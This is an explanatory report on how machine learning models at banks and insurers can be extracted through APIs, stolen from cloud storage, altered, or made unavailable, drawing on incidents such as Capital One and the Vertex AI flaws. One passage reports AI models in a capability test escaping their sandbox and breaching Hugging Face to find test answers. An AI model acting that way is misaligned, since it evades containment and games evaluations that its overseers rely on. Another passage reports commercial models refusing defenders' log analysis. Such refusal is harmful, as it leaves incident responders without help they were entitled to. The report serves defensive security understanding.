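# Model theft, API abuse and tampering: cyber risks to machine learning systems in financial firms

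## How financial firms run models behind APIs, and what can be stolen or altered

Banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms use machine learning models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block, what premium to charge and how to answer a customer's question. A machine learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases. The programs that use a model's answers seldom contain the model. They send it the facts of a case through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests and answers between programs. A prediction API returns the model's answer, such as a default probability or a fraud score.

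Such a model costs money to build, and knowing how it works is worth money to anyone who wants to beat it. A thief can break into the machine that holds the model, or send enough queries to the prediction API to rebuild it from the answers. Researchers call the second method model extraction. An attacker who breaks in may instead alter the model and leave it running.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed the UK financial industry's use of AI four times since 2019. The latest round, reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received responses from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, says 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and scope differed between rounds. Worldwide, the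 Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level. Its sample included 203 fintechs, which tend to adopt early, and 149 traditional institutions. Of the firms, 74% were at least piloting AI for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling.

### One loan application

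Someone applying for a personal loan earns £3,000 a month, pays £900 a month on existing debts and missed one payment last year. They enter their income and debts in a form on the lender's website, or on the site of a broker that passes the enquiry to several lenders at once.

The lender's software converts the form into numbers the model can use, a step called feature preparation. Here, it divides 900 by 3,000 to get a debt ratio of 0.30. The information about the missed payment comes from a credit bureau, a separate company that keeps repayment records on most adults. The lender's program requests it through the bureau's API and identifies itself with an access key, a secret string of characters that works as a password for programs. The bureau owns the records and controls the system that serves them.

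The program now sends two numbers, 0.30 and 1, to the prediction API. Behind it sits the lender's scorecard, the industry's name for a simple credit formula:

p = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The pair of inputs (debt ratio and missed payments) is x, w = (3, 0.8) contains their weights, and β = −2 is a constant that sets the starting level. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability of default. For this applicant, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 1 − 2 = −0.3, and σ(−0.3) is about 0.43.

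The API returns 0.43 to the lender's decision software, which compares it with a cut-off. If the lender refuses anyone at 0.5 or above, the applicant gets the loan. A real lender would set a far lower cut-off, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy because it corresponds to a weighted sum of zero. With a second missed payment, the sum would have been 0.5 and the probability 0.62, so the lender would have refused. Real scorecards take more inputs, but many have this same form, called logistic regression.

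Who owns the model in this chain depends a good deal on the lender's size. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) drew on 42 interviews from late 2023, mostly about fraud and cybersecurity systems. Some of the largest banks employed hundreds of AI developers and trained models on their own data. Smaller institutions relied more on vendors, and many firms found that their vendors were using other vendors. In Britain, DIGIT reports, third parties now supply 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

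In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance sample, 39% of traditional institutions relied on their own premises or a local cloud for hosting, against 23% of fintechs, and three cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry. A lender may therefore own its model but run it on a cloud company's servers, or it may rent the model too and own little more than the approval cut-off.

### What an outsider can learn from an answer

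Weights are numbers that a computer learns from training data, in this case the lender's records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. The scorecard has three weights, counting β, while a large language model has billions. Either set fits in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

Access to that file is called white-box access. Someone who can only send inputs, called queries, and read the answers has black-box access. Their query budget is the number of queries they can afford, or can send before anybody notices. Money rarely sets the limit. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early study of model theft through queries, found that Google let model owners charge as little as $0.50 per thousand queries. A loan applicant can send far fewer queries, because every full application needs a plausible identity and usually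 leaves a record at a credit bureau.

How much an outsider learns from each query depends on what the model returns. The 0.43 in the example is a confidence value, a probability returned with a decision or in place of one. An outsider who sees only "approved" learns that the weighted sum fell below zero, while one who sees 0.43 can work out that the sum was close to −0.3. Four of the five cloud services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed routinely returned confidence values. Those were general-purpose services, and a bank has less reason to show strangers its raw probabilities.

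Tramèr and colleagues also separate direct queries, where the attacker chooses the model's inputs, from indirect ones, where the attacker supplies raw material and the owner's software prepares the inputs. Financial firms mostly allow indirect queries. Our loan applicant can change the debt ratio by lying about income, but cannot enter a false number of missed payments, because the credit bureau supplies that figure. Much of the published research assumes that the attacker can set every input, and that assumption needs checking each time a study is applied to a lender's model.

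An attacker who has gathered enough answers fits a substitute model to them. This copy can be judged on accuracy or fidelity, which are often confused. Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Fidelity is the share in which the copy gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. Suppose the lender's model judges 850 of 1,000 past borrowers correctly, and a copy agrees with it on 990 of them. The copy's fidelity is 99%, and its accuracy must lie between 84% and 86%. A rival's independently built model might be 87% accurate but agree with the lender's on only 800 borrowers, so it would be useless as a copy despite being more accurate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a fidelity figure means little unless the query budget is also given.

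Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester picks. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement between the copy and the original twice, once on cases resembling the training data and once on inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could accept. The first figure is more relevant to a competitor interested in ordinary borrowers, and the second to a fraudster looking for unusual inputs on which the model fails. The U.S. Treasury's definition of model extraction uses the phrase "functionally equivalent", which describes a copy that agrees with the original on every possible input. A copy can fall well short of that and still do harm.

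### Which models finance uses, and which of them face outwards

The best breakdown by model type comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which is now two years old. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported use cases. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Transformers, the design behind large language models, came second with 10%, followed by random forests and single decision trees. Linear models, which include scorecards, and older neural networks had smaller shares.

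By October 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. That share can rise without firms retiring their boosted trees, because a firm can add ten writing assistants and keep the same credit model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance still found classical machine learning in 75% of firms, slightly more than the 71% with generative AI.

An attacker cares less about how common a model is than about whether anyone outside can query it.

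| Model type | Typical work | What an outsider gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Consumer credit | A decision, perhaps an interest rate or reasons for refusal |
| Boosted trees | Fraud checks, insurance pricing, credit | A payment that clears or fails; a price quote |
| Neural network | Card fraud, document reading, trading signals | A payment outcome, or only the firm's orders in the market |
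| Language model | Customer chat, staff assistants, coding | Free text in a customer chat; nothing from staff tools |

Insurance quotes look like the most exposed item here, because a quote is an exact number, anyone can request one, and the requester supplies most of the inputs. An attacker learns far less from each query to a fraud model, since the only visible result is whether the payment went through. Each test also puts a real card or account at risk.

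Financial firms still use language models mostly internally. Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 16% used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the year. The firms in the U.S. Treasury interviews had mostly avoided the public APIs of generative AI providers and instead ran the models inside their own cloud networks. This keeps the public from reaching the prediction API, but staff and suppliers still can.

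### Three meanings of "API theft"

People use "API theft" for three quite different events, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

An attacker can copy a model through its API by sending queries, recording the answers and training a substitute model on them. The firm's model file stays in place, and the logs show only requests and replies. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) traces the exposure to the convenience of machine learning sold as a service, because the easy access that attracts customers helps attackers just as much. Stealing the weights file is a different attack, which requires a break-in or help from an employee and yields the exact model at once.

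Theft can also mean taking the keys to an API. Someone who finds the lender's credit bureau key in published code can make requests in the lender's name, read whatever the key gives access to and leave the lender with the bill. They haven't copied a model, and the lender can shut them out by replacing the key.

The phrase can also mean taking data out through an API. A badly built loan API might return a customer's file to anyone who supplies the account number. This would expose personal data, and it could happen even at a firm that runs no models.

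One of these events can make another easier. A stolen API key lets someone copying a model send more queries, under a trusted name. The copy can then help expose people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that many attacks that infer facts about those people work better with white-box access, and a copy provides something close to it.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harm by what the owner loses. If a rival learns that the scorecard's numbers are 3, 0.8 and −2, the lender has lost secrecy, but its decisions are as good as before.

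Loss of integrity means the model no longer gives the answers its owner intended. Suppose an intruder changes the scorecard's weight on missed payments from 0.8 to 0.08. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and five missed payments, who used to score 0.95 and be clearly refused, now scores 0.33, and the lender makes the loan. Scores for applicants with no missed payments stay the same, so routine checks on typical customers could miss the change.

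Loss of availability is the simplest of the three and means that the API stops responding. The cause might be a flood of requests, a failed supplier or a deleted file. Until someone fixes the problem, the lender has to assess loan applications by hand or stop lending.

The U.S. Treasury lists four cyberthreats to AI systems, none of which concerns availability. Model extraction is a loss of secrecy, as is data leakage, in which an attacker queries a model until it reveals confidential data. Poisoning is a loss of integrity. The Treasury's definition of poisoning covers both corrupting the training data and altering the weights directly, but these are better kept apart, because an attacker can do the first from outside by feeding a firm bad data, while the second requires access to the file that stores the weights. The last threat is evasion, in which someone shapes an input, such as a payment,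 so that the model misjudges it. The Treasury describes this as corrupting the model, which is slightly imprecise because evasion changes the model's decision but not its weights.

### Who attacks, and what they want

A fraud ring can use a copy of a firm's fraud model to practise getting its payments and applications approved. RAND's short threat description, *Model Extraction*, calls stolen models safe "training ranges" for finding weaknesses before an attack on the original. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly says that an attacker can study the copy offline, where the owner's access controls and usage limits don't apply. The ring doesn't need to copy the whole model, only enough to predict reliably how it treats payments like the ring's own. One large firm told the U.S. Treasury that models trained on its own records had cut fraud by an estimated 50%, which gives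 some idea of what a ring could regain by evading them.

Competitors want the knowledge in a model without the cost of acquiring it. A rival insurer with a good copy of a pricing model could undercut the owner on profitable customers and leave it the rest. The copy would only need to match the original moderately well on ordinary customers. Firms that sell predictions also worry that their own clients may copy a model to stop paying for each query.

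The U.S. Treasury notes that trusted staff are more likely than outsiders to have direct access to AI systems and can harm them more easily. An engineer leaving for a new job may want to copy the weights file, and one paid by a fraud ring may want to alter it. Limits on API queries would not stop either engineer, because someone with direct access to the file does not need the API.

The aims of states are harder to identify. A foreign government has little use for a consumer scorecard, but it could plausibly want financial records on particular people, the weights of an advanced language model hosted by a bank's supplier, or the ability to halt payments in a crisis. Halting payments would be an attack on availability and would involve no copying.

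Most institutions in the U.S. Treasury interviews said successful real-world attacks had so far relied mainly on social engineering (tricking staff or customers) and identity spoofing. Many also thought the risks from AI tools went little beyond ordinary software weaknesses. The interviews are three years old, and they are weak evidence about extraction in particular, because a firm still has its model after someone copies it through the API and may never discover the copying.

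## Theft and loss of access through cloud and model suppliers

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy the file that holds its weights. Many financial firms keep that file on a cloud provider's computers, so its safety depends on both the firm and the provider. Relying on a supplier also means that a firm can lose access to a model if the supplier's systems fail or a government orders the supplier to stop providing it.

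### Who secures what

Cloud providers split security work with their customers. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) protects the buildings, hardware and networks, along with the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer's responsibilities depend on what it rents. A firm that rents a virtual server has to patch the operating system, manage its own applications and configure the firewall. A firm that rents storage leaves the operating system to AWS but still chooses the encryption options and decides who may read the data.

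Suppose the lender with the three-number scorecard moves it from a virtual server to a managed machine learning service. The lender has less to patch and fewer chances to get patching wrong, but it still has to decide which people and programs may read the scorecard file. The provider will release the file to anyone who presents valid credentials, because it cannot tell when the lender would object.

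### Where copies of a model sit

A model in the cloud is usually spread across several files or locations. Training produces it, a catalogue tracks it, a server runs it, and backups keep old versions, and each of these has its own permissions. Programs, like employees, hold permissions. Each program runs under an identity, called a role or service account, and anyone who obtains that identity's credentials can do whatever the program can do.

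| Place | What it holds | Permission that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket (a named container for files) | The weights file, and often the training data | Reading files in the bucket |
| Model registry | A catalogue of the firm's models and their versions | Exporting a model |
| Training job | Training data, and the weights as they take shape | Starting a job, which runs code under the job's own identity |
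| Inference server (the machine that answers queries) | A working copy of the weights | Deploying a model, or logging in to the server |
| Logs | Queries and answers, if the firm records them | Reading logs |
| Backups | Older copies of any of the above | Reading or restoring a backup |

Logs don't normally contain weights, but they can contain thousands of real queries with the model's answers, which someone could use to train a substitute model without querying the original. Backups are easy to overlook. A firm might tighten the permissions on its live storage bucket but leave last year's copy readable by much of the engineering department.

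### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 an intruder stole customer records from servers that Capital One, an American bank and credit card issuer, rented from a cloud provider. The same steps would have worked on model files. An FBI agent described them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019).

A misconfigured firewall let commands from outside run on one of the bank's servers. The first command obtained the credentials of a role that, judging by its name, belonged to the firewall. The second used that role to list the bank's more than 700 storage buckets. The third copied files from the buckets that the role had permission to read.

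Only the first command exploited the firewall. The other two were permitted requests with valid credentials, and they worked because the role could read far more than a firewall seems to need. The bank's logs recorded this activity and showed that the role did not normally list buckets. The main copying took place on 22 and 23 March. Capital One learned of it nearly four months later, on 17 July, from a stranger's email.

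Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The intruder obtained about 140,000 Social Security numbers (the bank found another 4,700 in 2021), 80,000 bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Most of the records were credit card applications from 2005 to early 2019.

The stolen data also included credit scores, credit limits, balances and payment histories. Capital One mentions no stolen models in its account, but lenders build credit models from these kinds of records. A thief could use them to train a usable model without access to the bank's own.

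The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had moved to the cloud around 2015 without an effective risk assessment. The OCC also criticised the bank's network controls, its handling of alerts and its internal audit, which had missed many weaknesses. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

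All these failings were on the customer's side of the division, but one bank's carelessness does not fully explain them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the same person scanned the provider's customers for the same firewall mistake and copied data from more than 30 of them, including a company that sold data protection. The design of the service probably contributed, since so many customers made the same mistake.

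### Flaws in the machine learning platforms

A customer that sets its own permissions carefully can still lose its models through permissions the provider chose. *ModeLeak*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws of this kind in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models (The Hacker News, November 2024).

One flaw let an employee who had permission only to train models read data across the customer's project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources. Vertex AI ran training jobs under an identity that Google had set up. By default, this identity could read and write every storage bucket in the project and read its database tables. The employee could put their own code into a training job and use the job's identity to read this data.

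To exploit the other flaw, the researchers deployed a model containing hidden code in their own test project. The code gave them the identity of the inference server. That identity had read-only access, which was enough for them to download every model running in the project.

They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a file of extra weights that adjusts a general language model to a firm's own data, so it contains the part that the firm paid to develop. Google had disabled the export button for these models, but an intruder could still copy the adapters from storage. Google has fixed both flaws.

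*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a further study for Unit 42, describes another problem. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a bucket, Google's software for developers made up a name from the customer's project ID and region. The software checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it. Because bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, an outsider who knew the project ID could register the name first and receive the model.

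The outsider could also replace the file with an altered one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it (see "Tampering with a model in use"). None of this required access to the victim's project, but it worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region. Google completed its fix in a version released on 15 April 2026. The fix protects only customers who install it, so banks remain partly responsible for their own protection.

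In a separate study, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to attack the cloud project of the firm running it. Google then revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. The revision helps customers who read it and then change the settings.

Unit 42 carried out the *ModeLeak* attacks on its own test project and reported no thefts from real customers. Its parent company also sells protection against such attacks. But Google changed its software in response to two of the studies, which is good evidence that the flaws were serious. Unit 42 studied Google's platform, and its results give no reason to think rival platforms are safer.

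### The Hugging Face breach

Unit 42's poisoned model would reach a bank if an employee downloaded it from a public repository. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used repository for sharing models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that began with a malicious dataset. The company's systems process datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a processing machine. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that public models or datasets had been altered, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean.

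Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI system behind the intrusion was its own. Fortune (2026) called the episode "the first significant autonomous AI hack". OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could fetch software packages only through an internal relay. They found a previously unknown flaw in the relay and used it to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

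Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, reports that the breach did not directly affect the financial industry but presents it as a warning to banks that deploy AI agents. The breach is also relevant to banks that only download models, which are probably the larger group.

Hugging Face advised users, including any banks with accounts on the site, to replace their access keys and review recent activity. The public models appear to be unaltered. If the intruder had altered a popular one, banks that downloaded it would have received the altered version from a source they trusted.

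A bank can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the model version it tested and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The copy also lets the bank carry on if the repository goes offline. The hash proves only that the file is the one the bank tested, so a file that was malicious from the start will still match. Even testing requires care because, according to Hadad's study, a common file format for models can run code as soon as a program opens the file. The bank should first open the file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

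During the clean-up, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on the company's own machines. A bank whose incident plan relies on a commercial AI service could also have its requests blocked during an attack.

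### Losing access without a theft

Financial firms tend to rent from the same few companies. Retail Banker International gives estimates of up to 30% of the worldwide cloud market for AWS, about 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google, for a combined share of at most 63%. Finance looks even more concentrated, since three companies served 80% or more in the Cambridge survey, although the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

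*When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, describes two dangers in dependence on cloud and model suppliers (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). A breakdown at a single provider can affect many firms, as can a single policy decision, and both have now happened.

The breakdown began on the night of 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automatic updating program were working on the same directory entry. The slower copy overwrote the entry with an old version. The faster copy then deleted that version because it was old, which left the database with no address.

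The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand, which took a little over two and a half hours. By then other services had built up backlogs, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage affected companies including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood (Weiss, 2025, *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*). In Britain, the monitoring site Downdetector showed 6,925 outage reports for Lloyds at 9:31 that morning, according to The Independent. Customers of the Australian bank ANZ had intermittent problems for much of the day, according to Retail Banker International. The chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the government had not designated AWS a critical supplier (Computer Weekly, 2025). The section "What supervisors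 require and what firms report doing" discusses the power to make such designations.

Whether a model stayed available would have depended on how its owner had set it up. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but new ones would not start. A credit model on a permanent server therefore had a fair chance of continuing to work, provided that nothing else it needed was down, while one on servers that start on demand was much less likely to. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

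Some customers could not sign in to AWS, even in other regions, and for nearly three hours customers could not open a support case. A firm that planned to switch regions by hand might not have been able to log in to do so.

A second cloud region would not have helped firms that relied on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic switched both off late on Friday 12 June, after the U.S. Commerce Department barred it from providing them to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to disable the models for all users, so American firms also lost access.

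According to Crisanto and colleagues, the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that could let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for 100 vetted American organisations, including some banks. It lifted the control on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard that dealt with the problem.

The immediate damage to finance was probably small. The cut-off lasted 19 days, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before it began, so few firms can have built much on it. A similar order against a model that a bank had used for a year would be far worse, and could stop the bank's customer chat overnight. Nationality also affected who regained access first. A bank in Frankfurt with excellent security and a strong contract could still have waited longer than a vetted bank in New York.

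### Defences against theft and their limits

**Narrow permissions** would have done most to contain the Capital One breach. If the firewall's role had been unable to read the application records, the intruder would have obtained at most a list of bucket names. Unit 42 recommends that very few people be allowed to deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and that firms separate test systems from live ones. The drawbacks are mostly staff time and delay, since someone has to approve each exception. The inference server must still read its own model, so anyone who takes over that server gets at least that model. Customers also cannot easily narrow the permissions of an identity that the provider created, and they may not know it exists.

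Encrypting stored files gives limited protection against anyone who gains the right permissions, because the storage service decrypts files for any program that has them. Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but acknowledged in July 2019 that the intruder's access had also decrypted it. Some fields, including most Social Security numbers, stayed protected because they were secured separately with different keys.

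Customer-held keys are meant to stop a cloud provider from reading a firm's files on its own. The firm stores the master key in its own hardware, and the cloud service has to request use of the key whenever it opens the model. The firm can log or refuse these requests, or cut off the provider altogether. This protects backups and unused models well, but it is less effective for a model in service, because the server needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer. Customer-held keys also create a new way to lose access. If the key system fails, the model cannot restart, and if the firm loses the key, it loses every copy that depends on it.

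**Limits on outbound traffic** restrict where a server can send data. An inference server does not need to connect to unknown addresses on the internet, and blocking those connections would hinder hidden code in a poisoned model. OpenAI's test environment allowed only one outbound route, and the models escaped through a flaw in it.

The Capital One intruder sent the copying commands from outside addresses and used stolen credentials to reach the storage directly, so a limit on the server's traffic would not have stopped the intruder. A rule that the credentials work only from the bank's own network would have been more useful.

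Alarms for unusually large transfers are poorly suited to detecting theft of most financial models, because the models are small. The example scorecard's three numbers take up 24 bytes at ordinary precision. A boosted model with 1,000 trees, 63 nodes per tree and 20 bytes per node is about 1.3 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, so a firm has a reasonable chance of noticing the transfer.

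Confidential computing is designed to protect a model while it is in use. The processor keeps memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip. Through a step called attestation, the processor can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running. The firm's key system releases the decryption key only if that statement matches approved software. In principle, this prevents the cloud provider's administrators and other customers on the same machine from reading the weights.

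In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to the machine could defeat this protection. Battering RAM, from a team led from KU Leuven, describes an attack that uses a $50 device between the processor and its memory to redirect encrypted data. In TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic to newer memory chips and recover secret keys. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

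Intel and AMD, whose processors the attacks targeted, treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their protections. This gap is tolerable for a consumer scorecard, since few fraud rings can get someone into a data centre to tamper with the hardware. It matters more for the weights of an advanced language model, which a state might recruit a technician to steal. Confidential computing also does not protect against flaws in the approved software or stop someone from copying a model by querying it.

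**Hosting on the firm's own premises** removes the cloud provider, but the firm must take over the provider's share of the work, including patching. A large bank may do this well, but a small lender probably won't patch as quickly as AWS or Google. Owning the machines also doesn't make the software on them safe. The relay that failed in OpenAI's test was another company's product running on OpenAI's own systems.

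### Second suppliers and exit plans

Firms protect themselves against losing access mostly by arranging alternatives. A second cloud region covers a local fault like the one in Virginia, and a second cloud provider covers the failure of a whole company. Neither helps if a government bars a model itself, and a second American AI supplier may be subject to the same order. In that case, the most robust fallback is a model with downloadable weights run on the firm's own hardware, with some loss of quality.

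Switching providers is much easier when a firm owns its model file. It can run the same boosted trees on another provider's servers and get the same answers. A firm that rents a language model has to replace it with a different one, which will respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm needs to repeat its tests before customers use the replacement.

An exit plan sets out how the firm would leave a supplier, quickly if necessary. It should list every system that depends on the supplier and say where the firm keeps usable copies of its weights, data and code. It should also cover how the supplier will delete what it holds, including backups. The AWS outage suggests also testing whether staff can carry out the plan when they cannot sign in to the supplier's system or reach its support desk.

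The lender with the scorecard could easily move its model, which has only three numbers and would run on a laptop. But it would still need the software that turns an application into a debt ratio, and a working connection to the credit bureau, which supplies the missed-payment figure. If the bureau uses the same cloud provider, running the model elsewhere won't restore lending.

Each extra copy of a model kept as a fallback also adds to the risk of theft. A model that runs with two providers and has backups in both exists in at least four places, each with its own permissions, and an intruder needs only one of them to be badly configured. For a fraud model that has to run without interruption, the extra copies are probably worth the risk. A pricing model that the firm can do without for an afternoon may be safer in one place, with a manual procedure for cloud outages.

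## Unprotected APIs and stolen access keys

Even if a lender secures every copy of its model file, it must still let other programs reach its prediction API, and the credit bureau must let lenders reach its records through an API. An outsider who finds one of these APIs unprotected, or who obtains a working key, can send requests that look much like a customer's.

### Four checks on every call

Before an API fulfils a request, its software should check who is calling (authentication), what that caller may request (authorisation), how much they may request, and whether the input is valid. Akamai's *What Is OWASP API Top 10* treats authorisation as a separate step from authentication, because a caller can prove its identity and still have no right to the record it requests.

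OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten most serious API risks. Eight of the categories in the 2023 list fit the four checks fairly well.

| Check | OWASP categories for its failure | What could happen at the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | Broken authentication | A stranger gets credit decisions without a key |
| What they may ask for | Broken object level, object property level and function level authorisation | A broker reads another broker's applications, or changes the approval cut-off |
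| How much they may ask | Unrestricted resource consumption; unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | One caller floods the API, or submits thousands of invented applications |
| Whether the input is valid | Server side request forgery; unsafe consumption of APIs | The software opens a web address that a stranger supplied, or trusts a corrupted reply from the bureau |

The other two categories, security misconfiguration and improper inventory management, are common reasons why a check is missing. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10* warns that firms without an inventory may leave outdated, vulnerable versions of an API running.

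Object property level authorisation has the clearest bearing on model theft. It concerns single fields within a record. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Updates Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023) explains that OWASP created the category by merging two older ones, excessive data exposure and mass assignment. Suppose the lender's website shows an applicant only the word "approved", but the API's reply to the browser also contains the probability, 0.43. The lender is then unknowingly exposing confidence values to anyone who inspects the reply.

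Mass assignment is the reverse mistake, in which the API accepts a field that the caller should not be able to set. If the lender's API lets the web form overwrite the bureau's figure for missed payments, an applicant can choose both of the scorecard's inputs. The lender then loses the protection of preparing the inputs itself.

Even a sound model can produce a wrong result if the system does not check its inputs. The scorecard refuses the applicant with five missed payments at a score of 0.95. If the form accepts monthly debts of −£3,000 against an income of £3,000, the debt-to-income ratio becomes −1, the weighted sum falls to −1 and the score falls to 0.27. The lender then makes the loan, although the scorecard has worked as designed.

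The 2023 list has no separate category for injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in what should be ordinary data. SC Magazine's *What Is the OWASP API Security Top 10* places injection under unsafe consumption of APIs and gives the example of a malicious supplier using it to steal a company's data.

### The Experian credit score API

In April 2021 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that a lender's website had let anyone look up the credit scores of tens of millions of Americans. Bill Demirkapi, a student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, found the problem while shopping for a student loan. One lender offered to check his eligibility if he entered his name, address and date of birth. He looked at the page's code and saw that it called an API belonging to Experian, one of the three big American credit bureaus. SiliconANGLE's *Experian exposes credit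 scores through unprotected API* (2021) identifies the API as Experian Connect, which lets lenders automate requests for credit scores.

Demirkapi found that he could call the API directly without authentication. The date-of-birth field accepted all zeros, so a name and a postal address were enough to get a person's FICO score, a widely used American credit score, and up to four "risk factors" that help explain why the score was not higher.

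He wrote a small program to automate the lookups, and KrebsOnSecurity tested it on a friend who had agreed. It returned a score in the mid-700s, which matched the one the friend got from Experian, and risk factors that included too many accounts with consumer finance companies. People with a security freeze on their credit files were protected, because a freeze blocked this API.

At least three of the four checks had failed. The API did not establish who was calling, gave any caller anyone's score, and accepted an impossible date. KrebsOnSecurity does not say whether the API limited the number of lookups. It also does not report that criminals had used the API, so this was a data exposure with no known theft.

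The lender needed to make the call from its own server, where visitors could not see it. Adding a key to the page would not have helped, since every visitor could have read the key in the page's code.

Demirkapi refused to tell Experian which lender it was. He suspected that hundreds or thousands of companies used the same API, and he feared that Experian would fix only the one leak. Experian worked out the lender's name anyway, and the access soon stopped working. Experian said it had confirmed "a single instance" and that the episode "did not implicate or compromise any of Experian's systems". That is true only in the sense that nobody broke in. The scores came from Experian's API, and Experian could have required every lender's program to authenticate itself and could have rejected the zeros whichever site they came from.

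The scores would have been of little use for copying the FICO formula, because that requires the inputs as well as the scores, and the API returned nothing from the credit file except the risk factors. But a fraudster could have used the scores to pick out people with good credit to impersonate.

Authentication also fails when someone gains access by lying about who they are. KrebsOnSecurity describes an identity theft service, exposed in 2013, whose operator obtained consumer credit data directly from an Experian subsidiary by posing as a private investigator.

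### How keys leak and what a thief can do with one

Programmers often paste an API key into code while testing and later upload the code to a public repository. A key built into a mobile app reaches everyone who installs the app, and some of them will know how to extract the key. *API 02:2023 — Broken authentication*, a guide to the OWASP category, lists keys in web addresses among the common mistakes. Servers routinely log the addresses they receive, so many employees can read those keys in the logs.

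Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants in December 2024 over stolen access keys for its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to language models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, the thieves had scraped customers' keys from public websites.

A careful firm can also lose keys through its suppliers. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day. Dependencies are ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. The group used the compromised components to collect credentials and then moved into victims' cloud systems.

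The damage depends on what the key gives access to. A credit bureau key exposes repayment records. A thief with a broker's key to the lender's prediction API can extract the scorecard, and the lender's logs would show only a known customer sending more applications than usual. Any query quota would count the thief's queries as the broker's (see "Limiting and detecting extraction at the API").

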